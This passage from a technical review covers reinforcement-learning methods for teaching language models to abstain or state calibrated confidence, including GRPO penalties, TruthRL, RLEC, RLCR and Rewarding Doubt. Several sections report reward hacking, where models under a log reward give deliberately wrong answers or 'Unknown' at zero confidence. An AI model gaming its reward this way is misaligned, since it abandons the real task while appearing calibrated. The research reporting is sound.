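With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$, so abstaining is better. An answer with a 90% chance has an expected reward of $0.9 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the decision. A model that followed the rule perfectly would get at least 75% of its attempted answers right, and usually more, because it would attempt only questions it had a more than 75% chance of getting right.

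The model doesn't have to calculate $q$ to learn this. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the penalty is 3 and eight responses contain three right answers, two wrong ones and three abstentions. The average reward is $(3 - 6)/8 = -0.375$. The abstentions earn 0, which is above average, so the update makes abstaining on this question more probable. Abstention gains whenever the share of right answers among the attempts (60% here) is below the threshold. Under correctness-only reinforcement learning, abstentions and errors both earn 0, so the update can't favour one over the other. GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which matters a great deal when the threshold varies.

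### Penalties that are too small or too large

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not be a substitute for training it to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested eleven frontier models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed abstention and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and their behaviour barely changed as the penalty rose. At 100 points, they would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

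Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty in training. For each penalty value, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The training set was 80,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out which are which. With a penalty of 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

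Abstaining on every puzzle was not the best policy under a penalty of 20. With that penalty, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above about 95%, and many of the easy puzzles evidently met that threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 10 and rescored it with a penalty of 20. It averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while universal abstention earns 0. Training with the larger penalty had therefore failed to find a better policy that was within the model's ability.

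A likely reason is that a model makes many errors early in training, and abstaining is the quickest way to stop losing points. Once all the sampled responses to a question are abstentions, their rewards are equal and provide no training signal towards answering. The run with a penalty of 10 nearly got stuck this way. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles reached 97% at around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. The penalty for badly formatted or overlong responses may have further encouraged abstention, since it was half the penalty for an error. At the highest setting, an attempt that exceeded the length limit lost 10 points.

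The trade-off was more gradual on real mathematics problems. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on 2,538 problems with sixteen samples each. The last two columns of the table apply different penalties to the published rates.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
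|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed almost half of the errors and reduced right answers by one percentage point. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 points and right answers by about 25 points. The second increase is justified only where an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

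### TruthRL and the fixed penalty

The puzzles and mathematics problems test reasoning more than memory. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a fixed penalty of 1, equivalent to a threshold of 50%, to factual questions, where completion confabulation is the main concern. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages, and used another language model to grade the answers. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG when it could read the pages. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

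| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" on unknown questions | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The row for "I don't know" on unknown questions is a version of R-Tuning that counts a question as unknown if none of 256 sampled answers is right. The last two rows differ only in the reward. The three-way reward halved the errors but lowered right answers by 3.7 points, so it is the better choice whenever the penalty for an error is more than about a fifth of the value of a right answer. The pattern was the same without the web pages. Llama got 38.7% right and 16.3% wrong with the three-way reward, compared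 with 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong with right-or-wrong training.

Wei and colleagues compare methods using the same score that TruthRL maximises in training, which gives it an advantage over methods trained for other goals. This also explains why, when they tried rewarding abstention with −0.5, 0 and 0.5 points, 0 gave the best score. With errors scored at −1, these rewards favour answering only when confidence exceeds 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. A score of right minus wrong is highest with a threshold of 50%, so a reward of 0 should do best. Abstention rose with the reward, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, as expected from the higher thresholds.

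Wei and colleagues also tried adding knowledge labels to the reward, giving a full point for abstaining on questions the model could not answer before training. This lowered the score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge boundary moved, a weakness shared by labelled fine-tuning.

The grader matters as much as the penalty. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on nearly everything, with 3.6% of its responses wrong and almost none right. A rule that compares text will reject many correct answers because of their wording. If it accepts only a fraction $s$ of correct answers, the apparent chance of being right drops from $q$ to $sq$, and when $s$ is below the threshold, abstaining always has the higher expected reward. Under correctness-only training,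 the same grader would slow learning but would not make abstaining the best policy.

The gains appeared in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. They also extended beyond the training questions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and correct answers rose slightly. The version trained on "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% of these problems.

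### Thresholds that change from one question to the next

A fixed penalty trains a model to use a single confidence threshold for answering. A student checking homework and a doctor checking a dose would want different thresholds, and serving both would take two models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026; first posted December 2025) tried to train one model for every threshold. Their goal, which they call behavioural calibration, is that given any threshold $t$, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least $t$ and abstain otherwise.

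The direct approach puts the threshold in the prompt. For each training question, Wu and colleagues drew $t$ at random between 0 and 1. They added an instruction, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, to answer only if more than $t$ confident, followed by the scoring rule. The reward used the matching penalty of $t/(1-t)$. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it at intervals up to step 60 on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

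Wu and colleagues reported that training with many sampled thresholds failed. The model made errors less often as training went on, but it abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave. It abstained too much even at a threshold of 0, where any answer is worth trying, so it often did worse than a model trained on correctness alone. The ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the threshold rose. They concluded that sampling so many thresholds made the training signal too noisy, and they abandoned the approach after these preliminary runs.

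Their other variants keep the threshold out of the prompt. The model always answers and states its confidence $p$, and a program outside the model withholds the answer if $p$ is below the user's threshold. To train this, Wu and colleagues rescaled the three rewards to 1 for a right answer, $2t-1$ for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves the decision rule unchanged. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds instead of sampling one at a time. If every threshold is equally likely, the average is

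$$R = 2pv - p^2 = v - (p-v)^2,$$

where $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a point for correctness minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A second version gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which punishes confident errors more heavily.

Another variant takes its confidence estimate from a second network, so the model does not have to state a number. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train this network, called the critic, to predict the reward a response will earn. When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the prediction is an estimate of the probability that the response is correct. Wu and colleagues use the critic's prediction at the end of the response.

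They tested all of these on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems the model gets right when it answers all of them, and the calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE. The last column is the average of $R$, calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores. A model that abstained on every problem would score 0.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Average $R$ |
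|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | −0.31 |
| Trained on correctness only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | −0.16 |
| Stated confidence, all thresholds equal | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.23 |
| Stated confidence, extremes weighted | 36.4% | 0.854 | 0.174 | 0.19 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.47 |

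The training greatly improved both discrimination and calibration without lowering accuracy. Wu and colleagues' small model was better than GPT-5 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on these problems, a result they emphasise. However, they had trained the small model on mathematics with this goal and had only prompted GPT-5. A user who wanted correct answers would still be better off with GPT-5, because its much higher accuracy outweighs its poorer discrimination. GPT-5 scores about twice as high as their best model on the reward they designed.

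They also asked for a confidence value on each step of a solution, so that a program could highlight the doubtful steps. The training data marked only final answers as right or wrong, so they had to combine the step values into one number. Multiplying the values let the model be overconfident at every step. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, a reasonable figure for a wrong solution, even though no single step looks doubtful. Using the lowest value instead forces the model to place its doubt on a particular step. This worked better, with an AUROC for individual steps of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for multiplication and 0.617 before training. The critic didn't help with individual steps because its prediction dropped when the model detected a contradiction, often long after the mistake that caused it.

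Training with equally weighted thresholds raised the model's AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 on SimpleQA's short factual questions, with no further training before the test. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, which is still very large. Because the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, an error of that size means its stated confidence was typically about 50%.

### Why the prompted threshold had no effect

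He, He and colleagues (October 2026) returned to the direct approach in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and argued that the training algorithm had caused the failure. Their explanation concerns the step where GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

In a group of eight responses with four abstentions and four errors, a threshold of 0.5 gives each abstention a reward of 0 and each error −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstentions +1 and the errors −1. At a threshold of 0.9, each error gets −9. The average is then −4.5 and the standard deviation 4.5, so the results are again +1 and −1, and the larger penalty makes no difference. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards, because the result depends only on how many responses got each one.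 A group in which all the rewards are equal produces no update.

The penalty can affect the update only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He et al. counted the groups during training and found that such groups were rare and became rarer, while groups in which every response earned the same reward came to dominate. The model therefore received almost the same signal for every threshold, so training gave it little incentive to use the number in the prompt.

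RLEC subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. A group of errors and abstentions then pushes the model towards abstaining in proportion to the penalty, while a group of right answers and abstentions pushes it towards answering by a constant amount. Over many questions, the two pushes balance at the threshold.

The penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. It is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a few questions with high thresholds can outweigh all the others. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$, which preserves the decision rule. With $b = 0$ the rewards are the original ones. With $b = 1$ they are $1-t$ for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t$ for a wrong answer, so no penalty exceeds 1. RLEC raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that rewards differ strongly between thresholds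 early on and training is stable later. It also caps training thresholds at 0.9.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, which ask the model to combine facts from supplied paragraphs. They removed the paragraphs containing the evidence from some of the HotpotQA questions. They tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the threshold in the prompt increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Their reproduction of Wu's prompted variant hardly changed. In a test on two years of AIME problems with thresholds 0.01 apart, the rate of wrong answers fell much faster than the rate of right ones.

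They also compared RLEC with RLCR, a method that trains stated confidence with a Brier-based reward. For this comparison, they added a program to RLCR to apply the threshold. The figures below pool all the test questions. "Shortfall" is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the requested threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. A right answer scores $1-t$, a wrong one scores $-t$, and abstaining scores 0.

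| Model and training | Accuracy without abstaining | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, correctness only | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B, correctness only | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

The 30B model trained with RLEC did poorly on obscure facts, which the pooled figures don't show. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it had a shortfall of 0.368. That implies an accuracy of about 9% on the questions it chose to answer at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. If it had answered every question, it would have got 8.3% right. Abstaining reduced its errors, but the model barely separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Its score of −0.132 was better than the −0.311 for RLCR but worse than it would have got by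 abstaining on every question.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The evidence for the diagnosis is good. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation and changed nothing else in RLEC, the thresholds stopped making a difference. The older method still failed when they gave it sixteen responses per question instead of eight, which should have produced more groups with all three outcomes. Unlike Wu's original, the reproduction starts from a base model, adds HotpotQA to the training data and uses a prompt that gives the threshold without the scoring rule. But both versions failed in the same way, so these differences probably don't explain the result.

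Even without the division, the model again failed to distinguish the thresholds during training when $b$ was fixed at 1. The evidence for raising $b$ gradually is weak. On the 4B model, keeping it at 0.5 gave a smaller shortfall (0.008) and a higher score (0.222) than the gradual schedule. He and colleagues preferred the schedule mainly because it preserved slightly more accuracy and separated the thresholds earlier. They trained each version only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

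The study is less fair as a comparison with behavioural calibration in general. The baseline it clearly beats is the variant that Wu and colleagues had already reported as a failure, and the study omits their successful variants. RLCR is a close substitute, though, because its reward is the same formula as Wu's version with equally weighted thresholds. The results against RLCR are mixed. At 4B, RLCR has the higher score, and its larger shortfall seems to be an artefact. He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that never states 90% confidence gets a shortfall of 0.9 at that threshold, or 0.090 averaged over ten thresholds. This is exactly RLCR's pooled shortfall, and also its shortfall on GSM8K, where it gets 93% of the problems right. At 30B, RLEC wins overall because of HotpotQA and the two sets of factual questions, while RLCR is slightly ahead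 on four of the five mathematics and science benchmarks.

He and colleagues describe RLEC as the first successful training of a single model to follow explicit thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with varying penalties in the prompt. Its abstention rose with the penalty "monotonically but weakly", and it did not match their separate models. The RLEC model responds much more strongly. RLEC shows that one model can learn to follow a threshold given in the prompt, but not that this works better than having the model state its confidence.

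### A fixed penalty or an adjustable threshold

A fixed penalty suits a system with one purpose, where the harm from an error is known, such as a tool that drafts answers for a pharmacist to check. It is the easiest version to train and needs no special prompt or outside program. The developer can train models with a few different penalties and compare them, weighting errors by the harm they would do in use. It makes sense to start low, since a penalty of 1 had almost no downside on MATH, while a penalty of 20 produced a useless model on the puzzles. Models with different fixed penalties can also be combined. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to their most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one whenever it abstained, which gave 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. However, the last model in the chain had no penalty for errors, so this arrangement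 improves accuracy but gives up the option to abstain.

An adjustable threshold makes more sense for a general assistant whose users face different risks. Stated confidence is more flexible than a prompted threshold because a user can apply a new threshold to an existing answer. A prompted threshold requires a new response each time, but it needs no outside program and allows finer settings than the RLCR model that He and colleagues tested, which stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1. With either method, the model may not meet the threshold. A developer who wants to promise users 90% accuracy has to measure accuracy on the kind of questions those users will ask, especially if the questions concern obscure facts.

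## Rewards for stating a confidence level

A model that states its confidence leaves the choice of threshold to the person who reads the answer. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method He and colleagues compared with RLEC, trains a model to do this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason about a question, answer it, and then write a number $q$ between 0 and 1 as its confidence in the answer. The reward is

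$$R = v - (q - v)^2,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$.

### Why honest confidence pays

Let $p$ be the true probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

Since $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, the model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so a model that can choose between several answers does best by giving the one most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. If that probability is 30%, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, stating 1 earns −0.4, and stating 0 earns 0.

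The squared term changes how much reward the model gains by improving an answer. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925 to the expected reward, but raising it from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075. Correctness-only training would add 0.05 in both cases. RLCR thus gives a model little incentive to improve its weakest answers. On HotpotQA, however, its accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than with correctness-only training, and its expected calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37.

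Any given answer is either right or wrong, so Damani and colleagues treat the probability $p$ as the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information. In practice, $p$ is the share of right answers among cases the model can't tell apart. If a model can't distinguish answers it made up from answers it learned in training, the best it can do is state the average accuracy across both.

### Where the log rule fails

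The log rule, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. It gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Being proper doesn't guarantee that it works as well as the Brier score when added to the point for correctness. The table compares the expected rewards when the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right.

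| Response | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer, stated at 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Best answer, stated at 100% | −0.40 | unlimited loss |
| Deliberately wrong answer, stated at 0% | 0 | 0 |

With the log rule, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx -0.31$. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at zero confidence, gets $\ln 1 = 0$, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate that an honest attempt has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right exceeds about 65%.

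To see which rules avoid this, suppose a right answer earns a bonus of $\lambda$ and the scoring rule deducts a penalty $S(q,v)$. A model that states its true probability has an expected reward of

$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0).$$

This must not fall as $p$ rises. Because $q=p$ already minimises the expected penalty, a tiny change in the stated confidence makes no difference to first order, and the slope is

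$$W'(p) = \lambda - [\,S(p,1) - S(p,0)\,].$$

The bonus must therefore be at least $S(p,1)-S(p,0)$ for every $p$, so that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one stated at the same confidence. For the Brier score, this difference is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log rule, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough. With a bonus of 1, for example, a right answer at 1% confidence earns $1+\ln 0.01 \approx -3.6$ and a wrong one earns about −0.01.

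Tan and colleagues extend the result to rewards in which the bonus varies with the stated confidence. They also prove that any reward meeting the condition is a weighted average of the abstention penalties $t/(1-t)$ over all thresholds, plus a fixed amount at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. RLCR is the average in which threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, so its formula matches the one Wu and colleagues derived starting from abstention.

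### Whether models exploit the flaw

Damani and colleagues first tested the log rule on a task designed to expose the problem. The model was shown up to five random draws from five options of unknown probability and had to predict the next draw. It could also give the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence. The model trained with the Brier reward predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. The model trained with the log reward learned to answer −1 almost every time, and it got no draws right while having a calibration error of 0.

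The same team found no such collapse on HotpotQA, where the log version scored 59.5% and the Brier version 62.1%. They suggested that the behaviour depends on the data and the model's size. Their main test questions included all the relevant evidence, though, so they might not have noticed if a model gave up only when evidence was missing.

Tan and colleagues did find it on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions, each with two source paragraphs removed at random. This model is smaller than the 7-billion-parameter one in Damani's study. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

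| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus double-weight Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log at 0.19 weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Accuracy falls by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up when its chances are poor. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double-weight Brier row shows that a bounded rule can also fail if the bonus for a correct answer is too small relative to the penalty. Under that reward, giving up is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both failing rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero.

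As the last row shows, a developer can keep the log rule by using a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19. The condition then holds for all confidences above 1 in 203, and the developer can round any lower confidence up to that value.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good training, because the theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. One of Tan's rewards meets the condition by giving $q$ for a right answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, which punishes confident errors very heavily. On the easy DeepMath problems, it produced 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for correctness-only training and 51% for RLCR. Among the valid rewards, those that punish overconfidence more harshly generally left models less overconfident across the datasets Tan and colleagues tried.

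### Rewarding only the confidence

The log rule fails because the model can choose a worse answer in order to predict its failure. If the answer is already fixed, that option disappears. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the log rule in this way. The model first answers a question. The training procedure then treats the answer as part of the prompt and updates the model only on the confidence it writes next. The expected reward is $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, with slope

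$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero only at $q=p$. There is no need for a correctness bonus, since nothing the model writes at this stage can change whether the answer is right. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the method replaces confidences of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, with confidence stated as a whole number from 0 to 10. A program counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with an accepted answer exceeded a set level. The table compares the result with three alternatives for the same model.

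| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked for a number | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The trained model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than sampling ten answers did, and used only a few extra tokens. The method also improved calibration and discrimination in four other models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, although calibration was less precise for some. Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.533 to 0.148. On QAMPARI, whose questions each have several correct answers, the model gave a confidence after every item. Its ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082, but its AUROC rose only from 0.605 to 0.695.

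Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and gave it a calibration reward with no bonus for being right. When they applied the reward to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers at zero confidence, and accuracy fell to 0. This happened with the Brier score, so using a bounded score does not prevent the collapse without a bonus for correctness. When they applied the reward only to the confidence and the analysis before it, so that it did not train the answer, accuracy held at 62.0%.

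That second version was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may reinforce each other. They also note that their starting model may have been poorly suited to further training, because correctness-only training had left it stating near-certainty about almost everything. Rewarding Doubt began with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better. Rewarding the confidence alone is the safer choice for a developer who wants to keep a model's answers as they are. RLCR is meant for training that should also improve the answers.

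### The RLCR training loop

Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They prompted the model to give four parts in a fixed order, each in its own pair of tags: the reasoning, the answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and the confidence. A separate format reward encourages the model to include all four. For HotpotQA, they used 20,000 questions. They removed one of the two essential paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would meet questions it could not reliably answer.

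At each training step, the model writes 32 responses to a question. A program extracts each answer, checks it against the answer key, and calculates a reward from the result and the stated confidence. GRPO then compares the responses with one another. Suppose there were only four responses, two right at 90% and 60% confidence and two wrong at 90% and 20%. Their rewards would be 0.99, 0.84, −0.81 and −0.04, with an average of 0.245. The update would make both right answers more probable. It would discourage the wrong answer at 90% most strongly, because its reward is 1.055 below average, and the wrong answer at 20% much less, because its reward is 0.285 below. This method doesn't require estimating $p$ in advance, so it has no labels that can go out of date.

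Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because doing so might help the model learn from examples where its confidence is extremely wrong. Later, He and colleagues blamed this division for the failure of prompted thresholds.

A faulty answer checker also distorts the stated confidence, because the model learns to state the probability that the checker will accept its answer. If a checker rejects one in ten correct answers, the model will learn to state 81% confidence in an answer that has a 90% chance of being right. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can verify almost perfectly, because checker errors could make training unstable.

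The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration, and the written analysis for a smaller part. When the HotpotQA model skipped the analysis at test time, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A developer who needs short responses can therefore drop the analysis and keep most of the improvement in calibration.

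On mathematics, the analyses stayed generic and seldom mentioned particular steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues therefore tried a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. They took the base model's solutions to 500 problems, had DeepSeek-R1 write an analysis of each without a confidence score, and fine-tuned the model on the combined text. The warm-up raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. On other subjects, however, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

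The researchers first suspected that fine-tuning had made the model forget what it knew. But its responses showed that it often reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number between the answer tags. Accuracy returned to 49.8% when they added a line to the prompt telling the model not to put numbers there if the question had nothing to do with mathematics. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit the model learned by training only on mathematics. A broader training set might prevent this.

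### From a score to an abstention

RLCR doesn't reward a model for saying "I don't know". The checker marks that response wrong, so it receives at most 0, while a guess with any chance $p$ of being right receives $p^2$ on average if the model states its confidence honestly. A model that maximizes this reward therefore guesses at every question and states its confidence in each guess. A user who sees only the answers will see as many made-up ones as before.

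A separate rule must use the confidence score to decide when the model abstains. Wu and colleagues, for example, used an outside program to apply the user's threshold. If the stated confidence is ten points too high, a 75% threshold will allow answers with a 65% chance of being right.

Training a model to abstain doesn't teach it to state usable confidence levels. Damani and colleagues trained a version that earned half a point for abstaining, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31. The model had learned whether a question fell above or below one confidence threshold, but little about how far above or below.

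Tan and colleagues leave open how a model should respond to questions that lack essential information. It could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or it could guess with a confidence near 0. Both responses are honest, but a program that hides answers below a confidence threshold would show only the first. Which response the model learns depends on whether the answer key accepts "not enough information" as correct.

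Besides guiding abstention, confidence scores can help choose among sampled answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to a question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than with an ordinary majority vote.

### Several answers with probabilities

A single score doesn't tell the user what else might be true. If a model gives a diagnosis at 40%, a doctor will want to know where the other 60% lies. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list $K$ different answers in one response, each with its own confidence $q_i$. The reward is

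$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - v_i)^2,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is among the accepted ones and 0 otherwise. With $K=1$ this is RLCR. Two format rules prevent obvious tricks. The whole reward drops to zero if any answers are duplicates. On questions with only one correct answer, the model also loses its separate format reward if the confidences add up to more than 1.

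In one example from DDXPlus, a set of simulated medical cases, the patient has a fever and sharp chest pain and is coughing up blood. A model trained only on correctness answered tuberculosis with 95% confidence. The multi-answer model gave pulmonary embolism 45%, pneumonia 35% and tuberculosis 20%. The dataset lists pneumonia and tuberculosis as plausible diagnoses, but not pulmonary embolism. The multi-answer model therefore ranked a wrong answer first, but it also offered two reasonable alternatives.

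Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with $K=3$ and compared it with an RLCR model sampled three times. On DDXPlus, the multi-answer model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.65, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model. On short programming tasks, it averaged 1.38 correct programs per set instead of 0.89, and its first answer was right 48% of the time instead of 27%. The multi-answer version therefore suits tasks where someone will consider the alternatives, but it can be a worse choice when the user will act on the first answer.

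Calibration was good on DDXPlus, where the ECE of the first answer was 0.01. On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence it was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to give confidences that add up to 1, as if one of the three answers had to be right. The correct answer appeared in only 27% of the sets, so the total should usually have been far lower. The format reward discourages totals above 1, but not a total of exactly 1.

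The size of the rewards may help explain why training didn't end the habit. If a model states 33% for each of three answers that each have a 9% chance of being right, the avoidable penalty averages about 0.06 points, while including the right answer earns a full point. Puri and colleagues attribute the failure to too little exploration: the model rarely tried lower totals, so it rarely received the higher reward for them. An explicit "none of these" option might help, but they did not test one.

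### Uncertainty in words and in long answers

All these rewards score a number, but people usually express doubt in words. A phrase such as "I believe" has no fixed probability, so a training procedure can't directly compare it with the outcome. One solution is to score what a reader concludes from the phrase, which lets the model use any wording that leads the reader to the right conclusion. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained a model to write long passages that help readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions. It used simulated readers during training because collecting forecasts from people would have been too expensive. In the final evaluation, human readers made better-calibrated forecasts with this model than with the comparison models, and their accuracy was similar or better.

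LACIE, a 2024 method that Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared with Rewarding Doubt, trains a model against a simulated listener. On TriviaQA, its published ECE was 0.12 and its AUROC was 0.72, much worse than Rewarding Doubt's 0.023 and 0.859. The comparison is loose because the LACIE figures come from its own paper and the method is designed to convey confidence to a listener, not to produce an exact number.

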